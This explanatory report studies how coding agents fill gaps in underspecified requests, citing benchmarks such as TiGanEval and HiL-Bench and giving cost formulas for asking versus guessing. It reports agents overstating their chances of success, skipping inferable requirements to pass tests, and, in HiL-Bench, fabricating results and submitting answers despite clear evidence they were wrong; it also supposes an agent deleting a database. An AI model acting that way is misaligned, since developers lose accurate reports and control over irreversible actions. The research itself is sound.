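Fares and Herbold ran a much smaller study, but they asked about behaviour as well as speed. The engineers in it programmed industrial robots at AKE Technologies. Customers' data could not leave the building, so the researchers ran Claude Code with GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model, on a local server. On two days eight weeks apart, the engineers did six kinds of routine task, half with the agent and half without. They rated five statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) before they started and again after each day.

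| Statement | Before | After the second day |
|---|---|---|
| I want to use AI in my work | 4.5 | 4.33 |
| It speeds up development | 3.5 | 3.33 |
| It understands the tasks correctly | 3.25 | 2.0 |
| It keeps to the company's programming standards | 3.0 | 1.67 |
| It leads to better results | 2.5 | 1.67 |

The engineers finished 4 of 21 tasks within the time limit with the agent and 14 of 21 without it. They lowered their opinion of the agent's work but still leaned towards thinking it made them faster, the same mistake METR's developers made.

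The engineers may also have misjudged a real improvement. Before the second day, the researchers gave the agent the robot language's manual and a rules file. An automatic checker then found no violations of the company's standards in 5 of 8 agent-assisted solutions, compared with 2 of 10 on the first day. Yet the engineers' rating for compliance with those standards fell from 2.0 to 1.67 over the same period.

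The study had four engineers on the first day and three on the second, so these averages are weak evidence about engineers in general. It also used a niche robot language and a model that could run on a single local graphics card. The study is more useful as a close look at how people revise their expectations, including how the researchers had to revise their own.

### Why experts get it wrong

Fares and Herbold had already shown that a language model could rename variables, reverse a robot's path and shift its positions when each change was isolated. They expected the agent to do best on the three tasks built from those changes, but it did worst on them. It did best at generating a large set of near-identical movement routines from a list of coordinates. Making many small changes that must fit together inside an existing program turned out to be a different task from making one small change,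 even though the two seem similar.

Vafa and colleagues found the same unevenness in single answers. Llama-2 70B correctly tracked which players had swapped positions in a football match, but failed on an almost identically worded question. Newer models may well answer both correctly, but a developer still can't tell from the wording of a task whether a model will fail at it.

How hard a task seems to a developer is a poor guide to how hard it will be for an agent. In METR's first trial, AI slowed developers down more on the kinds of task they knew best, although the evidence for this is only moderate. One developer who had never used Git hooks (scripts that Git runs automatically at certain points, such as when someone makes a commit) thought AI had saved him three hours. Others found that AI lacked the undocumented knowledge they relied on, such as which odd-looking line of code had to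 stay so that old data would keep working.

The same request can also produce different results on different days. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, which allowed Vafa and colleagues to estimate a probability by sampling five answers from GPT-4 to the same prompt. In an agent, an early difference can lead to larger ones. One run may open the shop's customer list, which already has numbered links, and copy them. Another may never open that file and build infinite scroll instead. A single run therefore shows a developer only one of the possible results. If the agent succeeds at a kind of task 60 per cent of the time, two runs in a row will both succeed 36 per cent of the time, so two good results are weak evidence that it is reliable.

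Asking the agent how likely it is to succeed doesn't solve the problem, because agents are often overconfident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that some agents predicted a 77 per cent success rate but succeeded 22 per cent of the time. Agents' estimates were best calibrated when the prompt told them to look for bugs. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), agents predicted a range for an algorithm's score. The real score fell within that range 32 to 61 per cent of the time, depending on the set-up. Most scores outside the range were worse than predicted, and the predictions did not improve as a run went on.

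Forecasts of an agent's success can fail in discrimination or calibration. A forecaster with good discrimination gives higher odds to the tasks that succeed. If she is well calibrated, 70 per cent of the tasks she gives a 70 per cent chance will succeed. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) treats these as distinct properties. It tests a small model that estimates whether a larger agent will fail, and finds that the small model separates successes from failures reasonably well. But the paper warns against any use that depends on the probability itself until further work has made the estimates more reliable.

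### Scoring one's own forecasts

A developer can check her own predictions for both properties by keeping a text file. Before each run, she writes down what would count as success and how likely she thinks it is. For the orders page, success might mean numbered links, no new library and no correction needed. Defining success before the run stops her from adjusting the standard to fit what the agent built, and it may remind her of a requirement she forgot to put in the request. After the run, she records 1 for success and 0 for failure.

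The usual way to score such a list is the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. Lower is better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. Suppose she has forecast ten tasks and six succeeded:

| Forecasts | From the six successes | From the four failures | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% every time | 6 × 0.1² = 0.06 | 4 × 0.9² = 3.24 | 0.33 |
| 60% every time | 6 × 0.4² = 0.96 | 4 × 0.6² = 1.44 | 0.24 |
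| 80% for six tasks, of which five succeed; 30% for four, of which one succeeds | 5 × 0.2² + 1 × 0.7² = 0.69 | 1 × 0.8² + 3 × 0.3² = 0.91 | 0.16 |

Always forecasting 90 per cent scores worse than a coin flip, because each failure adds 81 times as much to the score as a success. Always forecasting 60 per cent is perfectly calibrated for these ten tasks, but it gives every task the same chance of success. The third forecaster's score is a third lower because she can tell likely successes from likely failures.

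The score also rewards honesty. If the true chance of success is *q* and she forecasts *p*, her expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term comes from chance, and she can't reduce it. The first is zero only when she forecasts the true probability. If *q* is 0.6, the second term is 0.24, and a forecast of 0.9 adds 0.09. The incentive to be honest is easy to break. METR paid its outside experts according to squared error, with a minimum payment of zero, and Becker and colleagues acknowledge that this minimum meant an honest answer did not always earn the most.

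A developer can use her forecasts to decide what to delegate. In Vafa and colleagues' framework, if the harm from a wrong result is α times the benefit of a right one, the model is worth using when its chance of success is at least α/(1 + α). For a throwaway script, where the harm and benefit are about equal, 50 per cent is enough. For a database change where the harm would be nine times the benefit, she needs 90 per cent.

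Ten tasks give only a rough estimate, since six successes out of ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 30 to 80 per cent. It helps to note the kind of task and the model beside each forecast, and to start a new list when the model changes. No one seems to have tested whether keeping such a list makes developers better at predicting their agents. The agents in *The Little Scientist* could see their past predictions and did not improve.

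## Writing the request: what developers leave out and how the agent fills it in

The developer's eleven-word request for the orders page leaves the agent to choose between page links and scrolling, decide how many orders to show at once and which come first, make sure the search box still covers every order, and either write the code or install a library. The developer could answer some of these questions immediately, would never think of others, and couldn't answer a few even if asked.

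### Three kinds of omission

The first kind is wording with more than one reading. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". Given the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one programmer would return 1, 2, 3, 4, keeping a single 2. Another would return 1, 3, 4, removing every 2 because the number appeared twice. "Pagination" is also ambiguous. A developer with one reading in mind rarely notices the other, so she has no reason to add the word that would exclude it.

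A developer also leaves out what seems too obvious to mention. The shop's newest orders have always come first, and nobody would expect a filter that a colleague set on page 1 to be gone on page 2. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) defines an implicit assumption by three conditions: the prompt doesn't state it, the code behaves as if it were true, and at least one alternative would also fit the prompt but make the program behave differently. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o is prompted to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target. Its seven lines of code return the positions of the numbers instead of the numbers themselves, and an empty list if no pair exists, though the prompt specified neither behavior.

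The last kind is requirements the developer doesn't know about. For example, if the server sends every order at once, the orders page needs a change to the server code. The agent can't learn this by asking her, so it has to find it in the project. If it doesn't, she will find out when the new page is as slow as the old one.

An agent can also infer a requirement and still leave it out. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, distinguishes between unstated behaviour that a reader could infer and behaviour that only the task's author had in mind. It warns that agents may recognise an inferable requirement but skip it, because training that rewards passing tests gives no credit for untested behaviour and harnesses often tell agents to make minimal changes. A developer's instruction to "keep the change small" could have the same effect.

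### Why short requests work between colleagues

People often leave things out of requests, and it usually works. The philosopher Paul Grice explained why in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). Speakers try to say as much as the purpose of the exchange requires and no more, and listeners assume they are doing so. A colleague who hears "add pagination to the orders page" can therefore infer that the developer wants the same style as the customer list, because she didn't name another.

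That inference works only if both of them know the customer list. The psychologist Herbert Clark used the term "common ground" for what two people both know and know that they both know. It comes from shared communities, shared surroundings and earlier conversation. In an experiment by Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), one person repeatedly described the same abstract figures to a partner who had to put them in order. Over the rounds, long descriptions shrank to phrases like "the ice skater", which would have meant little to a newcomer.

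A coding agent has a little of each source of common ground. It has learned much of what programmers share as a community from its training, it can read the project's files, and it has the current session. But it has never been in the warehouse where people call out page numbers. The customer list becomes common ground only if the agent opens that file, and the developer may not know whether it did. She is also likely to reuse phrases such as "the usual table" from last week's session, even though the agent no longer has that session.

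Experienced developers may supply more of this context than they realise. In *Two Beliefs About Coding Agents*, Breunig (2026) suspects that well-known programmers who report that an agent "just worked" had written fairly specific prompts without thinking about it. He also suspects that knowing the right term makes a large difference. A developer who writes "numbered page links" removes an ambiguity that one who writes "the list is too long, fix it" doesn't know exists. This is one practitioner's impression, based on conversations with developers and the many prompts he has read, and he notes that outsiders rarely see the prompts behind the success stories.

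### The most usual choice

When a request leaves something open, the model tends to fill it in with whatever most often follows in similar text and code. The files it has read can change which choice is most likely. Lahiri describes this as matching statistical patterns in the training data, with nothing to tie the result to this user's intent.

*DevIntent* (Haing, Vidra and Setty, 2026) tested how often the usual choice is the intended one. The researchers removed constraints from the wording of 49 small programming problems and gave two models the shortened prompts, each with one visible test. Hidden tests checked the removed constraints. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed the visible test 94.3 per cent of the time, and GPT-4.1 92.7 per cent. Averaged across problems, 54.5 per cent of Sonnet's passing solutions and 63.5 per cent of GPT-4.1's failed at least one hidden test. With so few problems,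 the difference between the models could be due to chance.

Each model wrote five solutions to each problem, and for more than nine problems in ten, either all the passing solutions missed a hidden constraint or none did. Running the same request again is therefore unlikely to produce a solution that meets a constraint the first one missed. When asked for the unique elements of a list, both models left them in their original order every time, although the hidden test required them to be sorted. When asked for the prime factors of a number, both always returned them in ascending order, as a hidden constraint required. The usual way of finding prime factors produces them in that order.

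The 54.5 per cent figure depends heavily on which constraints the researchers removed. In one problem, the program swaps upper and lower case, but must reverse the text if it contains no letters. A human colleague would not guess the reversal rule either. Because one person defined the intended behaviour for each problem, Haing and colleagues present the rate as a relative measure.

Some requirements are much safer to leave out than others. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) wrote 60 requirements for three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products) and left different ones out of the prompt. In 41.1 per cent of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98 per cent of the time. That share was 70.7 per cent for requirements about format and 22.9 per cent for those that apply only under some condition. The models are old and weren't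 working as agents, so the percentages will have changed. The gap between the two kinds of requirement probably remains, because a convention that suits nearly everyone is easier to guess than a special case.

Defaults also change when the model is updated. Yang and colleagues found that large drops in compliance after an update were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. One update to GPT-4o made it 48 per cent less likely to produce skimmable text when the prompt didn't ask for it.

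### Why good guesses still surprise people

Suppose 70 per cent of developers who ask for pagination mean page links and 30 per cent mean infinite scroll. An agent that knows nothing else does best by always building links, and it surprises 30 per cent of them. If it varied its answer in the same proportions, it would be right only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 per cent of the time. A more capable model can't beat 70 per cent without learning something about this developer or this project. (The agent on the orders page didn't even make the best guess, perhaps by chance, or perhaps because the commonest code in its training data is not what most developers want.)

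The more choices a request leaves open, the less likely the agent is to guess them all correctly. If a request leaves eight independent choices open and the agent guesses each correctly 90 per cent of the time, it gets all eight right 43 per cent of the time (0.9⁸).

| Open choices | Each right 90% of the time | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 81% | 96% |
| 8 | 43% | 66% | 92% |
| 16 | 19% | 44% | 85% |

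Eight choices is not many for a coding agent. Wu counted an average of 3.8 implicit assumptions in programs that averaged fewer than 11 lines, and an agent that edits six files makes far more decisions than that. But real choices are not independent. An agent that correctly infers that the developer wants her existing code reused has settled the library, the style of the links and probably the file layout together. If all eight guesses were always right or wrong together, they would all be right 90 per cent of the time, so the true figure lies somewhere between 43 and 90 per cent. Many wrong guesses also don't matter to anyone. Still, the table shows how an agent can be right about almost everything and disappoint most of its users. It also shows that a little more detail in the request helps, since specifying four of the eight choices raises the chance of getting them all right from 43 to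 66 per cent.

### TiGanEval: requirements the user doesn't know

Suppose an online shop's checkout keeps timing out and its owner tells an agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". The request logs show that most of the timed-out payments went through and only the reply was lost. An agent that follows the instruction will charge those customers twice. The true requirement, one charge per order, was in the records, but the owner didn't know that a retry could violate it.

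*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) opens with this example. Annotators for the paper read 100 sessions from SWE-chat, the collection of published logs used in earlier sections, and found that 56 per cent of opening instructions omitted requirements that later proved necessary. Tang and colleagues' figure of 15 per cent for underspecified instructions is lower, perhaps because a developer can add a missing requirement in her next message without complaining.

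The annotators also judged that the agent could have inferred 52 per cent of the useful requirements that users added later. The paper's introduction describes these as inferable "from the project itself", but the instructions also let annotators count evidence from the session so far, including errors that appeared while the agent worked. The share an agent could have inferred before it started is presumably lower.

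TiGanEval, the benchmark that Liu and colleagues built to measure such inference, has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks. Each has five true requirements that a program can check, and the agent can discover all of them from the project's code, its records or experiments. GPT-5.6-Terra plays a user who knows only some of the requirements and may be wrong about the cause of the problem. Each task has two versions of the opening instruction. The full version states all five requirements, while the partial version covers none of them in 39 per cent of tasks, one in 50 per cent and two in 11 per cent. AI agents drafted the tasks from fully specified ones, and human experts then checked that the evidence pointed to a single correct behaviour and that no file revealed the answer.

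In one task, a man called Marek wants a nightly check that compares his company's servers with their declared settings. His message asks for a record he can audit, a queue for the person on duty at seven in the morning, and one compliance number for the Monday review. Of the task's five requirements, the message states only that settings reported in a different order don't count as a change. The agent can learn the other four from the project's notes and recorded runs. One of them is that a problem lasting several nights should stay a single entry. Given the full instruction, GPT-5.6-Luna met all five requirements at its first attempt. Given Marek's message, it met one, and Kimi K3 met three.

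The benchmark reports a score, the share of requirements met, and success, which requires all five. The researchers also ran the partial instruction with two system prompts. The "evidence" prompt tells the agent that the owner's messages are evidence and may be wrong about causes, and that it should investigate the project. The "literal" prompt tells it to treat the messages as the complete specification. These are the results at the first submission for the eight strongest models, in per cent:

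| Model | Success, full instruction | Success, partial instruction | Score, partial, literal prompt | Score, partial, evidence prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 64.1 | 10.9 | 31.9 | 48.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 68.8 | 4.7 | 28.1 | 50.6 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 60.9 | 3.1 | 25.9 | 41.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 75.0 | 21.9 | 34.7 | 68.8 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 81.3 | 28.1 | 47.5 | 69.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.3 | 25.0 | 50.3 | 66.3 |
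| GLM-5.3-Flash | 78.1 | 10.9 | 41.6 | 58.4 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 82.8 | 18.8 | 30.6 | 55.3 |

The first two columns both use the evidence prompt. Success fell by 53 to 67 points when the models got the partial instruction. On the software tasks alone, it fell by 55 to 75 points, because nearly all the models did very well there with full information. So these models can do the tasks, but they often don't find out what a partial instruction leaves out.

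The drop is large partly because a task counts as a success only if every requirement is met. With the partial instruction, MiMo-v2.6-Pro met 69.4 per cent of the requirements. If a task had five requirements and the misses were independent, it would meet all five in 16 per cent of tasks. It actually succeeded in 28.1 per cent, which suggests that its misses clustered in some tasks, but that is still far below 69.4 per cent. The partial instructions also leave out a lot, since nearly nine in ten cover at most one requirement of five. Real requests may well leave out less. No Claude model was tested.

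Telling the agent to treat the instruction as evidence raised scores by 15.7 to 34.1 points over the literal prompt. That is a large gain for a change of wording, but the comparison overstates it because the literal prompt forbids the agent to infer requirements from documentation or failed experiments, which no ordinary harness does. A developer who adds "my description may be incomplete, so check the records" to a normal setup should expect a smaller improvement.

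### Plan mode and the failure audit

Many harnesses offer a plan mode, in which the agent investigates and writes a plan before it edits anything. Liu and colleagues tested plan mode on three models, giving each the partial instruction. The success rate stayed at 3.1 per cent for GPT-5.6-Luna, but fell from 21.9 to 17.2 per cent for Kimi K3 and from 25.0 to 21.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Luna's score rose by 4.3 points, while the other two models' scores each fell by more than 11. The agents often stopped exploring too early, wrote a plan that covered only part of the task, and then carried it out.

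The researchers conclude that a simple plan mode can't make up for a model that doesn't infer requirements. Their results support that for these three models, but they are weak evidence about plan mode as developers use it, because no human read the plans.

The researchers also audited 100 failed runs with the partial instruction, from all twelve models they tested, and gave each one a main cause:

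| Main cause of failure | Runs |
|---|---|
| The agent made up its own rule in place of one the project documents | 25 |
| A test run printed the violation, but the agent never fixed it | 21 |
| The agent fixed the reported case but not the rule behind it | 11 |
| The agent followed the owner's mistaken belief against the records | 10 |
| The agent never ran the experiment that would have settled the question | 5 |
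| A repair broke a requirement that the agent had already met | 4 |
| Collapse, such as repeating one call or running out of context | 24 |

The first five rows cover 72 runs in which the agent failed to use evidence. Most of the collapses came from small open models that could hardly do the tasks even with full information. These runs include later submissions, made after the simulated user had reported problems, so the table covers more than how agents first read a request.

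Surprisingly, in about a fifth of failures (the second row), the agent already had the evidence in its context, in output from a command it had run itself, but didn't change what it did. More context would not have helped those agents. The fourth row suggests that an agent may follow a confident but wrong diagnosis in the request even when the records contradict it. "The checkout times out and customers give up" is a safer opening than "the payment service needs a retry", unless the developer has checked the diagnosis.

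### Writing a fuller specification

The most direct remedy is to write more down. In spec-driven development, the developer and the agent first write a document that describes the intended behaviour, and the agent works from that. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, found such files in more than 73,000 public repositories, nearly all of them from 2025 or later. They also interviewed 21 practitioners, who reported more reliable agents but more time spent on planning and review. The practitioners used specifications selectively, mainly for new features. The researchers did not measure the reported gain in reliability, and eight of the practitioners had built tools for spec-driven development.

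More detail isn't always better. Many specifications in the study included implementation details, which may help the agent but go out of date as the code changes. Yang and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on stated requirements could fall by 19 per cent as the prompt grew to include more of them. Their best remedy was to state only the requirements that the model tended to miss. Current models follow long instructions better than the ones they tested. In TiGanEval, the full instruction brought average success on software tasks to 89 per cent, but that benchmark has only five requirements per task.

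A specification can only contain what its author knows. Writing one may help her notice an ambiguous word or an unstated assumption, but she won't learn that the timed-out payments went through unless the agent helps draft the specification and reads the payment records first.

### Tests and examples

A developer can also express what she wants as specifications that a computer can check. Lahiri calls translating an informal request into such specifications "intent formalization". The simplest specifications are tests, which pair an input with the expected output. A developer can also write conditions that the program checks as it runs, such as "no number in the result appeared twice in the input". A verifier can go further and prove that such conditions hold for every possible input. In the most formal approach, the developer writes in a specialised language from which a tool generates correct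 code.

The first end is the useful one for most developers, and the choice of example matters. In DevIntent's problem about unique elements, the visible test used a list that was already in order, so it fitted both the sorted and the unsorted reading. To tell readings apart, TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped build, has a model write several candidate programs, finds inputs on which their outputs differ, and shows the user a proposed result to accept or reject. For "find the shared elements from two lists", it might show 2, 2 as the result for 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3. If the user rejects that result, TiCoder drops the programs that keep repeats.

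In a study of 15 professional developers, participants correctly judged 84 per cent of AI-written code with TiCoder, up from 40 per cent without it. The problems were small benchmark functions, and generating many candidate versions of a six-file change would take far more computation. For the orders page, the developer could do something similar by hand and rule out infinite scroll with one sentence: "with 95 orders and 20 to a page, I should see links 1 to 5, and page 5 should show 15 orders."

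Tests need checking too, and only the user can say whether they capture what she meant. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for the same shared-elements task and that expert reviewers had labelled "strong". It required every item in the result to be in both lists and no item to repeat, so an empty result would always satisfy it. Newer agents still struggle to turn a specification into checks. In *SpecGuardBench* (2026), none of four agents, including Claude Code with Opus 5, wrote faithful checks for more than 63 per cent of 291 tasks. Some of the checks rejected correct programs because they were stricter than the specification. If the agent writes both the code and the tests, both may contain the same misreading.

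### Stating the purpose

A developer can add a reason in a few words. "Add pagination to the orders page, because the warehouse staff refer to orders by page number" excludes infinite scroll without mentioning it, and it helps the agent with choices the developer never considered. If staff find orders by page number, a new order probably shouldn't move existing orders to different pages while people are working. In Grice's terms, the developer has told the agent the purpose of the exchange, which the agent needs to infer what was left unsaid.

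The case for stating a request's purpose rests mostly on argument rather than evidence, and TiGanEval gives some reason for caution. Marek explained at length what he wanted the nightly check for, and the agents still missed most of what followed from it. An agent that knows the purpose can rank the options it has thought of, but it may still not open the file that would show it another option.

### Reviewing a plan or a list of assumptions

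A developer who reads the agent's plan can catch a misreading before it turns into code. A plan for the orders page would have mentioned infinite scroll, a new library and six files, and she would have objected to all three within a minute. Reading a plan is also easier than writing a specification, because people often recognise a wrong choice they would not have thought to rule out. But reading the plan doesn't show her what it leaves out. The plans in TiGanEval were incomplete because the agents had stopped looking, and a reviewer who shared the owner's partial knowledge might well have approved them.

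*AssumptionMiner* has the model list the decisions it made that the prompt didn't require, along with the code and an alternative for each decision. For a login system, the list might include storing passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break quickly. The developer picks a safer method, and the tool rewrites only the affected lines.

Wu tested the method on 180 short tasks with 676 known assumptions. The best combination of open models scored 0.816 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed items and false ones. This score counts a match whenever the model found an assumption of the right kind, such as one about error handling. When the model had to identify the same decision as the answer key, the score fell to 0.662. GPT-4o wrote the answer key, and people verified only 30 of the tasks. Security assumptions appeared in 3 per cent of tasks and were among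 the hardest to find, though they are the ones a developer would most want to see.

These scores don't show whether developers would read the list. Four items for a ten-line function is manageable, but a large change could produce a hundred, most of them trivial. A short list of the choices most likely to matter would be more useful, and a developer can ask any agent for one by ending her request with "tell me what you assumed". Such a list might expose a requirement she didn't know about, but only if the agent recognises that it made an assumption. If it reported "I assumed that a timed-out payment had failed", the shop's owner could say that he wasn't sure.

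### Specifying first or finding out by iterating

Developers disagree about how much to specify before the agent starts. Those who favour specifying first point to compounding errors and to cost. Each open choice is another chance for the agent to guess wrong, and later work builds on that guess. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested agents on chains of requests taken from the histories of real projects. Agents completed 66 to 84 per cent of individual requests, but they completed an average of 51 per cent of chains when nobody checked the work in between. They did almost as well building on code that had passed verification as on the developers' own code.

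That result also supports the case for iterating, because it counts against unchecked work, not against working in small steps. The best argument for iterating is that developers often learn what they need by seeing something that works. Software engineers have tried for five decades to write complete specifications first, and as Agarwal and colleagues recount, the documents were expensive and went stale. Agents can now produce a first version quickly. If one takes ten minutes and the developer can throw it away, spending half an hour anticipating every choice is a poor use of time.

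Iteration only corrects the faults the developer notices. According to Yang and colleagues, people usually start with a short prompt, look at a few results, and add an instruction for each fault they see. Rare but serious faults survive this process. The developer will notice infinite scroll as soon as she opens the page, but she may not find out about a double charge until a customer complains.

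A rough calculation can help a developer decide whether to state a particular choice in the request. If the agent would guess correctly with probability *p*, and a wrong guess would take *r* minutes to notice and repair, then leaving the choice open adds (1 − *p*) × *r* minutes of work on average. The choice is worth stating if that takes less time. For example, if *p* is 0.7 and the repair takes four minutes, leaving out "numbered links" adds 72 seconds on average, while typing it takes about three. If *p* is 0.9 and the repair takes 20 seconds, leaving out the number of orders per page adds only two seconds on average, so it isn't worth a sentence.

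It makes sense for a developer to write down whatever is unusual about the project or hard to undo, and let the rest emerge as the agent works. She can't write down requirements she doesn't know about, so she has to rely on the agent to find them, and it's worth telling it where to look. For anything that touches payments or customer data, "read the logs of past failures before you change this" is probably a better use of her time than another paragraph about the design. If she knows the answer but it isn't recorded in the project, the agent can also stop and ask her.

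## Whether the agent should ask or assume

Before starting on the orders page, the agent could have asked the developer whether she wanted numbered links or infinite scroll. She could have answered in a few seconds, but she would have had to notice the question, recall what she had requested and get back to her own work. If she had gone to lunch, the job would have waited. Whether asking is worth it depends on how likely the agent is to guess right and how much trouble a wrong guess would cause.

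### Comparing the costs

The calculation for what to put in a request also works here, with the time a question costs the developer, *c*, in place of the time she spends typing. If *p* is again the chance that the agent guesses right, and *L* is the time she loses to a wrong guess, asking is better when

(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*

Suppose a wrong guess causes 40 minutes of rework and a question takes 5 minutes. If the agent has a 70 per cent chance of guessing right, guessing adds 12 minutes of rework on average, so it should ask. At 95 per cent, the average falls to 2 minutes, so it should guess. The two options take equal time on average when the chance of guessing right is 1 − *c*/*L*, where *c* is the time a question takes and *L* is the rework time after a wrong guess. In this example, that is 87.5 per cent.

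The agent can also choose a reading, do the work and say what it assumed, for example "I used numbered links, with 20 orders to a page". Suppose the developer takes a minute to read this, and catching a mistake early cuts the rework to 10 minutes:

| Average cost in minutes | *p* = 0.7 | *p* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Guess silently | 0.3 × 40 = 12 | 0.05 × 40 = 2 |
| Ask first | 5 | 5 |
| Proceed and state the assumption | 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4 | 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.5 |

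Stating the assumption takes the least time on average in both cases, and with these time estimates the same holds for any *p* between 0.6 and about 0.97. It also suits the many surveyed developers who prefer to watch the output and step in when needed. But it only works if she reads the note. If she skips it, she loses the full 40 minutes when the guess is wrong.

### Actions that cannot be undone

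Stating an assumption helps because it makes a mistake easier to fix. But if the agent deletes a database that it assumed held only test data, telling the developer afterwards saves her almost no time. Suppose she would need 40 hours to rebuild the data. Even at *p* = 0.95, a silent guess would lose her two hours on average, and stating the assumption would add a minute to that, while asking would take 5 minutes. The agent would have to be about 99.8 per cent sure before it made sense to skip the question. If nobody could rebuild the data, the agent should ask whenever it has any real doubt.

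An agent that followed this calculation would ask much more often as the possible damage grew. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested agents on 69 families of tasks in running and deploying software, based on real incidents. It varied how clear the request was, how clearly the request identified the system to change, and how much damage the action could do. Signs of greater possible damage had only a weak effect on what OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex did.

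The agent also has to estimate *p*, and agents are often overconfident. If an agent puts its chance of guessing correctly at 95 per cent when the true figure is 70, it will guess without asking, and the developer will lose 7 minutes more on average than if the agent had asked.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a prompt that tells the agent to rate from 0 to 1 how much the request leaves open, and to ask the user if the rating reaches a set threshold. A rating of 0.5 means that the user probably has an unstated preference about at least one open choice. The right threshold depends on the task. If the rating is read as the chance of a wrong guess, the threshold should be *c*/*L*, which is 0.125 for the 40-minute mistake and about 0.002 for the database.

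### HiL-Bench: gaps that appear during the work

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents ask when they have to. It adds three to five "blockers", which are gaps that only a human can fill, to each of 150 programming tasks and 150 database queries. Of the blockers, 42 per cent are missing values, 36 per cent are ambiguous requests and 22 per cent are contradictions. One query is about "quick pit stops" but doesn't specify how many seconds count as quick.

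Many of the hidden requirements in the previous section could be found in the project itself, but these blockers can't. The researchers also rejected any blocker with a common default that an experienced developer might guess. *p* is therefore close to zero, and the agent should always ask. A language model plays the human, supplying the missing detail if the agent asks about a blocker and otherwise replying "irrelevant question".

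Most blockers only become visible once the agent starts work. A request for an "overall" rating looks clear until the agent opens the database and finds seven similar rating columns. To check this, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database requests and the tool for asking questions, but no access to the databases. It resolved 11 per cent of the blockers, compared with 61 per cent when it could explore the databases. The drop was smallest for contradictions, because both conflicting statements often appear in the request. The test covered only one model and one kind of task, but it suggests that a developer who says "ask me anything you need before you start" will hear about only some of the gaps.

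The benchmark scores agents on two things. Recall is the share of blockers that the agent resolves by asking, and precision is the share of its questions that target a blocker. Ask-F1 combines them:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent can't get a good Ask-F1 score by asking about everything. If it asks 50 questions and resolves four of a task's five blockers, its recall is 80 per cent and its precision is 8 per cent. Its Ask-F1 is then 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88, or 14.5 per cent, whereas the simple average of precision and recall would be 44 per cent.

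These are the main results, in per cent. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database queries** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 55.3 | 22.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 54.3 | 32.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 59.2 | 35.6 | 44.5 |
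| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 | 54.3 | 57.5 |
| **Programming** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3 | 2.0 | 23.5 | 56.5 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3 | 1.3 | 27.0 | 52.3 | 35.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7 | 5.3 | 36.2 | 47.5 | 41.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1 | 9.4 | 34.6 | 26.3 | 29.9 |

The models could do most of these tasks when they had all the information, so Trinh and colleagues conclude that the models lack the judgement to ask. The recall figures support this, but the drop in solved tasks makes the problem look larger because one missed blocker fails the whole task. If an agent resolves each of four blockers with probability 0.61, it resolves all four 14 per cent of the time. With three independent attempts, it has a 36 per cent chance of doing so at least once, which is close to Claude's 39.3 per cent on the database queries. The scoring also credits each question with at most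 one blocker, so an agent that combines three questions into one gets credit for only one blocker.

The GPT models rarely noticed a gap. When asked to find mentorship badges, GPT-5.4 dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for badges of any kind. Claude was more likely to notice a problem, but didn't always act on it. The researchers examined 20 database failures in which Claude could have asked for help but instead pursued the wrong goal or made something up to finish the task. In eight of them, Claude submitted its answer despite clear evidence that it was wrong.

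Newer models sometimes ask better questions. In the same paper, GPT-5.5 solved 32 per cent of the programming tasks when it had to ask, up from 1 per cent for GPT-5.4, and recall rose from 27 to 55 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 15 per cent, up from 9 per cent for Opus 4.6, but recall did not improve.

### Recognising a vague request

HiL-Bench has no complete requests, so it can't show whether an agent avoids asking unnecessary questions. *AMBIG-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 500 real bug reports and feature requests. GPT-4o wrote a vague summary of each, leaving out the details needed for a solution. Agents received either the original or the summary, with one of three prompts. The neutral prompt told the agent to ask if anything was unclear, and the strongest told the agent that its success depended on having all the details.

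The table shows how often each model asked a question when the request was vague, followed by how often it asked when the request was complete:

| Model | Neutral prompt | Moderate prompt | Strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% / 8% | 58% / 10% | 82% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% / 0% | 91% / 24% | 90% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% / 0% | 10% / 2% | 34% / 6% |
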